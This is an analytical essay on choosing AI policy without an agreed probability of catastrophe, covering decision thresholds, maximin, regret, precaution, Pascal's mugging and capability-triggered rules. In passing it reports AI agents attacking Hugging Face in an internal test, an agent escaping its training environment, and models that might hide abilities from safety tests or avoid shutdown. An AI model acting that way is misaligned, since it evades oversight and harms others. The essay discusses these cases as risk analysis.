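Optimists sometimes make the matching mistake of arguing that people who worried about earlier AI models have discredited themselves, because those models turned out to be safe. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander compares this to a patient taking an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams might not be safe, then gives the same warning at 250 and 500, and the patient takes each dose without harm. The patient then stops listening, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

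The doctor said that 100 milligrams might be unsafe, not that it would kill. That warning gives harm a low probability, so it can still be correct after many harmless outcomes. In Alexander's example about weapons deliveries to Ukraine, one theory holds that each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike, and another holds that there is no chance. After three deliveries without a strike, a person who began with even odds should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability.

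Forecasters who give a high probability of doom lose credibility much faster when nothing happens than those who give a low one. If someone had said that AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone in each of the past four years, and a reader had initially thought this as likely to be right as a theory with no risk, four safe years would cut the reader's confidence in the forecast from 50% to about 6%. Past alarms should therefore count more heavily against the people who raised them the higher the probability they gave. Many people who warned about earlier models gave no probability, so it is hard to say how badly their warnings failed.

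Alexander limits his argument to dangers that grow. A larger dose is more likely to be toxic, and he expects AI to become more powerful over time. The argument doesn't apply to someone who predicts before every American election that the winner will abolish elections, because nothing makes that outcome more likely with each election.

Sceptics can reasonably object that the comparison with the drug may not hold, because people disagree about whether AI could ever become able to kill everyone. Alexander thinks it would be surprising if AI could never hack important systems or help terrorists, and the events of 2026 support him on hacking. But AI could become dangerous in those ways without ever being able to kill everyone.

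Safe experience can raise both the chance that something is harmless and the chance that the next step will be disastrous. Suppose a doctor gives a 10% chance that a drug is harmless at any dose, and a 90% chance that one of ten increasing doses is the lethal threshold, with each equally likely. The first dose has a 9% chance of killing the patient. After nine safe doses, the chance that the drug is harmless has risen from 10% to 53%, and the chance that the next dose will kill has risen from 9% to 47%. A patient who has grown more confident in the drug and a doctor who is more worried about the next dose have therefore both understood the evidence.

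### Observations to agree on in advance

People can avoid interpreting every event to fit their existing view by writing down in advance what evidence would change it, by when and by how much. Each of the following questions could have an answer by the end of 2028.

These should raise a sceptic's estimate:

- An AI system copies itself, acquires resources and avoids shutdown outside a controlled setting, the ability that the adversarial collaboration picked out as its best crux.
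- Investigators find that agents like those in the July attack would seriously harm people to get a better score.
- An AI system takes an open-ended research project from idea to honest write-up and matches a human result it has never seen. This mainly affects the estimate of when superintelligence will arrive.

These should lower a pessimist's estimate:

- Developers trace the July behaviour to its cause in training and remove it, and outside testers find that it stays away in more capable models that can't tell the test from real use.
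- Automated researchers fix alignment failures that no existing benchmark can score, and independent experts confirm the result.
- AI progress returns to its pace of 2024 and 2025 and stays there for two years, even though AI does most of the programming.

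## Choosing what to do without an agreed probability

Governments and companies have to make some decisions about AI before those observations arrive. They can often do this without agreeing on a probability, because many choices depend only on whether the probability is above or below a certain level.

### When a threshold is enough

Suppose a government can let companies proceed at full speed or make them delay while safety research catches up. The table shows the loss from each choice in made-up units.

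| | AI is dangerous | AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1,000 | 0 |
| Delay | 200 | 20 |

Delay costs 20 even if AI is safe, because people wait longer for its benefits. It costs 200 if AI is dangerous, because waiting reduces the danger without removing it. The expected loss from a choice is each possible loss multiplied by its probability, added together. If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, the two choices have the same expected loss when

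1,000p = 200p + 20(1 − p)

p = 20 / 820 ≈ 2.4%

Delay is better if the probability is above 2.4%. Advisers who estimate 5% and 50% should therefore both recommend delay. An adviser who estimates 1% should recommend against it, even though 1% is much closer to 5% than 50% is.

If delay causes a loss of 200 even when AI is safe, and the other entries stay the same, the threshold rises to 200 / 1,000, or 20%. The adviser who says 5% should now recommend proceeding, although nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

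The starting range for Hubinger's claim had low, middle and high estimates of 0.2%, 1.7% and 9.7%. Only the high estimate favours delay if delay has small downsides, and none of the three does if the downsides are large. Hubinger's own estimate of "more than 10%" favours a delay with small downsides, but it favours one with large downsides only if he means more than 20%.

The table needs the probability of catastrophe if companies proceed, but Hubinger's claim, as rewritten, takes into account whatever governments do in the meantime. Someone who expects a strict ban could give a low overall probability of catastrophe and still think proceeding would be very dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. The decision should depend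 on how much each option changes the risk.

People can also disagree about whether delay works. If it removed less of the danger, so that the loss was 600 instead of 200, the threshold for a delay that gives up little would rise from 2.4% to 4.8%. If restrictions increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor think likely, delay is the worse choice at any probability.

### Disputes about danger and disputes about waiting

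The sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about the probability, and their final medians of 0.12% and 20% are on opposite sides of the 2.4% threshold. The expected speed of progress can also determine which side an estimate falls on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

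Amodei and Coxon agree about much of the danger but disagree about whether to wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also fears that holding back would put AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. In November he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. One of his reasons, that AI can be built safely, concerns the probability of catastrophe, but the others concern the harm that stopping would do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that AI strengthens national security, including defence against cyberattacks, and that competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power.

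A rough calculation shows how large the medical cost could be. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, every year of delay would cost 20 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a year's delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than

20 million / 8 billion = 0.25 percentage points

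Someone who thinks a year's delay would lower the risk from 10% to 9% should accept the delay, but someone who thinks it would lower the risk from 0.2% to 0.1% should reject it, and would have a strong humanitarian reason to do so. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would favour delay, and the chance that a rival country uses the year to get ahead, which would count against it.

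That last drawback depends on who else waits. In *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's proposals, Parekh (2026) relays Amodei's observation that the American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over China seldom exceeds a year. A leading company that waited a year alone could therefore lose its lead, and the United States could lose its own if all the American companies waited that long. If China waited too, neither would happen. Someone can therefore reject a pause by one country and support a joint one without changing their p(doom).

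A company also bears most of the cost of its own delay but only a tiny part of the loss from a global catastrophe, so its table would have a higher threshold than the public's. It therefore matters who decides. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. His objection would stand even if everyone agreed on the probability of catastrophe and what would be lost by waiting.

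### Rules that do without a probability

Under deep uncertainty, the parties may not even agree whether the probability is above or below the threshold. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without an agreed probability.

The most cautious rule is maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst loss is 1,000 from proceeding and 200 from delay, so maximin favours delay. This holds whether the loss from delay when AI is safe is 20 or 200.

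The usual objection to maximin is that it ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is. A person who followed it would never take a flight to a better job, because the plane might crash. In the table, it would favour delay even if the chance of danger were one in a trillion. Maximin's choice also depends on which outcomes people consider. If delay might let a reckless government build the same dangerous AI first, the worst outcome of delay is also 1,000, and maximin gives no reason to wait.

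Another rule, called least regret or minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest possible maximum regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have. Suppose proceeding turns out 800 units worse than delaying if AI is dangerous, and delaying turns out 20 units worse than proceeding if AI is safe. Someone following this rule should delay, because the most they could regret is 20 rather than 800. They should delay even if the 20 were 200, since that is also less than 800.

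Least regret includes missed benefits, which maximin leaves out, but adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse its result. Suppose someone proposes dropping all safety tests, which would bring a loss of 1,200 if AI is dangerous and a gain of 900 if it is safe.

| | Regret if dangerous | Regret if safe | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| Delay | 0 | 920 | 920 |
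| Drop all safety tests | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The rule now favours proceeding, although the losses from proceeding and delaying are the same as before. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding an extreme proposal to the list.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described a more practical approach, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts simulate a policy in thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. They revise and retest the policy until it does acceptably well in nearly all the futures. The parties don't have to agree on probabilities at the start, and they learn which of their disagreements affect the choice.

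A small version uses the three starting probabilities and both losses from delay, and adds a policy of proceeding under a stop rule, which requires companies to halt if tests find a dangerous ability. Suppose the loss under this policy is 5 if AI is safe, because of the tests and false alarms, and 400 if AI is dangerous, because the tests sometimes miss the danger. The table shows the expected losses.

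| Probability of danger | Proceed | Cheap delay | Expensive delay | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 20 | 200 | 6 |
| 1.7% | 17 | 23 | 200 | 12 |
| 9.7% | 97 | 37 | 200 | 43 |

The stop rule is never more than about 6 units worse than the best available choice. Proceeding can be 60 units worse, and delay can be 198 units worse if it turns out to cause large losses. A group that can't agree on the probability or on how much would be lost by delaying could still agree on the stop rule.

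However, this result depends on the assumed loss of 400. If AI systems could hide their abilities from the tests, raising the loss to 900, the stop rule's expected loss at 9.7% would be 92, hardly better than proceeding. Analysts also choose which futures to simulate and what counts as an acceptable outcome. If they include many disasters and few missed cures, cautious policies will look robust. Under deep uncertainty nobody can list every possible future, so even thousands of simulations may leave out the one that happens.

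### The precautionary principle

Governments already have a principle for dangers that science has not settled, called the precautionary principle. Under its mild form, adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people would object to that. Under the strong form, nobody should go ahead with an activity that might cause serious harm until they have shown it to be safe, which would rule out most advanced AI.

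The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A regulator who delays a new medicine until its safety is beyond doubt protects patients from side effects, but others may die waiting. If the principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the medicine and delaying it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others, partly through the availability heuristic.

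The same is true of AI. A ban might prevent extinction, but it might also delay cures or give an authoritarian state the lead. Someone who cites the principle to support a ban has to explain why those risks count for less. They might answer that extinction is permanent while a lost lead may not be. That is a good reason, but it requires comparing the risks on both sides, which the strong principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

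The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to save the principle by narrowing it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he uses conditions that John Rawls had set for maximin and recommends choosing by the worst case only when all of them hold:

1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
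3. The other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes under consideration must be realistic, so that nobody can use the principle against a purely imaginary threat.

AI fits the first condition well, and extinction meets the third. The second is much more doubtful, because people dying of diseases that AI might cure care a great deal about those gains. It is easier to meet for a delay of a few months than for a permanent ban, because a short delay gives up much less. Asking whether extinction is a realistic outcome reopens the main dispute, though people may be able to agree that it is realistic without agreeing whether its probability is 1% or 20%. Gardiner's version is therefore a better argument for a delay that is short or gives up little than for stopping altogether.

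### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If extinction is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. Suppose someone counts everyone who might ever live and raises the loss from proceeding in the first table from 1,000 to a trillion. The threshold for a delay that loses little then falls to about one in 50 billion.

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom shows where this reasoning can lead. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times its value. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and keeps raising the reward until the reward multiplied by the tiny probability that he is telling the truth is worth more than the wallet, so Pascal hands it over. Something has gone wrong, because anyone could take Pascal's wallet this way by promising a large enough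 reward.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in AI policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they warn that anyone who gives extinction an unfathomably large negative value will always make preventing it the top priority, as in Pascal's wager, where an infinite reward justifies belief in God however unlikely God's existence is. They add that the problem also arises with finite values, since even a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify spending vastly more on prevention, or stopping AI development altogether.

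However, a 1% or 10% risk isn't a case of Pascal's mugging. Most people consider it sensible to insure a house against risks well below 1% a year. One way to tell the cases apart is to count only people alive today. A 10% risk of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, so Hubinger's claim would justify very costly measures even without counting future generations. A one-in-a-billion risk means eight expected deaths, which would justify such measures only if one also counted an enormous number of future people. With 10 million billion of them, for example, the expected loss would be 10 million lives.

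An estimate of one in a billion for AI is also far too uncertain to support that calculation. Nobody can tell whether halting AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction or of causing it, perhaps by leaving humanity without the tools to stop some other disaster. When probabilities are this small, either guess is as easy to make as the other, and both involve vast losses. Some small probabilities still deserve attention. Aircraft engineers design for failures that should occur less than once in a billion hours, and test results, flight records and the large number of flights justify the effort.

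### What people tolerate from dams, reactors and aircraft

Regulators have decided how much risk is too much for other technologies. Globaia's page lists 1 in 10,000 a year as the tolerated risk of failure for one existing dam. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims to keep the risk of serious damage to a reactor's core at or below 1 in 10,000 a year. Under American aviation guidance, any single kind of failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 1 in 330,000 a year for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year. The table compares these limits with forecasts of AI-caused extinction, converted to the yearly rates given earlier.

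| Risk | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| One kind of catastrophic failure in an airliner | 1 in 330,000 |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters in 2022 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Failure of one existing dam | 1 in 10,000 |
| Core damage at one reactor | 1 in 10,000 |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts in 2022 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Extinction from AI, Hubinger in 2026 | More than 1 in 95 |

Hubinger's figure is about 105 times the dam limit. Even the superforecasters' figure is half the limit, and a dam failure is only a local disaster. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the large dams in the western United States, accounts for the scale of a disaster by considering expected deaths as well as the yearly probability of failure. A dam with a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a failure that would kill 100 people causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. The superforecasters' figure for AI, multiplied by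 8 billion people, gives an average of 400,000 deaths a year.

These comparisons have serious limits. Dam engineers can inspect the concrete and learn from past failures, whereas the AI forecasts rest on judgement. The nuclear figure is a goal, which the NRC does not use to decide whether to license a particular reactor. Core damage also need not kill anyone, as Three Mile Island showed. Regulators accept these risks partly because the public gets water, electricity and travel in return, so a technology with larger benefits might justify a larger risk.

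The comparison shows that a figure like 3% by 2100 is not negligible by ordinary standards, though it can't show that AI development breaks a safety standard, because none exists for human extinction. Anyone who gives that figure and supports proceeding should explain why the benefits justify the risk, or why no other option would lower it.

Regulators of aircraft and reactors also expect the developer to make the case for safety. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain training runs of their most advanced models. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. But OpenAI calls such cases an aspiration and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level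 of AI ability brings new complexity.

### Measures that help at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile on balance even if the risk from AI were negligible. Network security is one example. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during the autumn, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). These repairs help keep out human hackers even if no AI system ever tries to escape. Early detection of new diseases would also be useful, whether an epidemic arose naturally or was started by a terrorist who had used a chatbot.

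Such measures have a great political advantage because sceptics and pessimists can both vote for them without settling their other disagreements. But a commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. For example, better security might bring a gain of 5 if AI is safe but only reduce the loss from 1,000 to 900 if it is dangerous.

| Probability of danger | Proceed | Proceed with better security | Cheap delay |
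|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 22 |
| 10% | 100 | 86 | 38 |

In both rows, better security has a lower expected loss than simply proceeding. At 1% it is also the best of the three choices, but at 10% its expected loss is more than twice that of delay. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is therefore sound as a minimum, and a government can follow it immediately. Whether the minimum is enough depends on the probability and on how much would be lost by delaying. To argue that it is enough, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their view that restrictions would make the danger worse.

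### Research that could change the decision

Research on a disputed point is worth paying for if the answer might change what people do. The table shows the most a reader should pay for a study that would reveal for certain whether AI is dangerous, so the reader could delay if it is and proceed if it isn't. It uses the original losses, with delaying causing only a small loss.

| Probability of danger | Best choice without the study | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it | Value of the study |
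|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Proceed | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.7% | Proceed | 17 | 3.4 | 13.6 |
| 2.4% | Either | 24.4 | 4.9 | 19.5 |
| 9.7% | Delay | 37.5 | 19.4 | 18.1 |
| 50% | Delay | 110 | 100 | 10 |

The study is most valuable to someone at the threshold, who is least sure what to do, and much less valuable to a confident sceptic, who expects it to confirm a choice they would make anyway.

Real studies are imperfect. Suppose a test gives a warning for 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. A reader who starts with a 1.7% probability of danger should proceed unless the test gives a warning, which would raise that probability to 12% and justify delay. The test lowers their expected loss from 17 to about 8, so it is worth about 9 units, two-thirds as much as a perfect study. But if dangerous systems learned to recognise the test and triggered a warning only 20% of the time, it would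 be worth less than 1. Research into making AI tests harder to fool could therefore be worth more than running many more tests of the present kind.

The value of an answer also depends on who is deciding. The best crux from the adversarial collaboration was whether testers would find that AI could survive on its own. Blake, the sceptic, expected to be at 0.20% or 0.22% afterwards, and Yael, who was more concerned, at 19.4% or 30.5%. If delay sacrifices little, the threshold is 2.4%, which neither would cross, so the finding would have no value for their choice. If delay sacrifices a lot, the threshold is 20%, and Yael would cross it, falling from 22.9% to 19.4%, if the testers did not find that AI could survive on its own. Modest evidence can matter a great deal to someone near the threshold, even if it hardly narrows the gap between the two sides.

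Researchers could also study how much we would lose by waiting, which gets far less attention than p(doom). Suppose a reader puts the danger at 10% and thinks that, if AI is safe, delay is equally likely to mean a loss of 20 or 200. Their best choice is to proceed, with an expected loss of 100. If they could first find out which figure was right, they would delay if it was 20 and proceed if it was 200, reducing their expected loss to 69. Economists could study how long patients would wait for new treatments, and China specialists could study how quickly a rival would catch up, without having to predict what a superintelligence would do.

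### Rules triggered by measured capability

The stop rule in the robustness table is one of a class of policies that let developers proceed until their systems reach a measured level of ability. These policies appeal to both sides because sceptics who think AI will never reach the dangerous level expect to lose little under them, while pessimists expect them to stop development in time.

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal of this kind. Amodei's covers American legislation for companies at or near the frontier of AI. By Parekh's account, it would require the following:

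- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally.
- The government or licensed outsiders test the models and can block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the laboratories with access like that of employees.
- Companies wait before using a much more capable model to help improve the next one.
- Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

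The requirements for internal use and training are especially important because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered that test.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun a version of the waiting period, but it lasts 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends. The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this and that the company would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. These steps show that a leading company can accept at least a short delay, but waiting two weeks is poor evidence that it would wait three months without a law that also bound its competitors.

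OpenAI proposes that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability should change as safety methods improve, and that a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

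The proposal doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair for now, because without a number nobody can tell whether a company has broken the limit. But OpenAI has accepted that a laboratory should sometimes stop. It says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", when an agent escaped from a training environment in September.

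Perplexity would be easy to compare between companies, but it measures danger only indirectly. Developers can teach a model to break into networks after it has learned to predict text, so its hacking ability might grow while its perplexity barely changed. A trigger based on a particular dangerous ability is closer to what people fear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives an example from August 2026, when the company was strengthening its security and monitoring after early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. But such triggers require someone to think of the dangerous ability in advance and design a test that the model can't recognise.

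Lawmakers could instead base rules on the amount of computing used in training, which is known before a model exists. The dispute over this is largely about cost. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is about a hundredth of what the leading models use, and he says it would burden small developers and favour richer laboratories. His objection is a reason to set the cutoff higher or exempt small companies, but not a reason to reject limits on the most advanced models.

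Lawmakers could also define the trigger by the harm a model might do. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential Anthropic draft under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such a rule could apply long before a system was able to kill everyone. But almost any useful tool could conceivably contribute to 50 deaths, so officials would have to decide how likely the harm must be. They would still need a probability, but for a smaller and more familiar kind of event, on which forecasters can build a track record.

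Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Governments may still impose limits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models.
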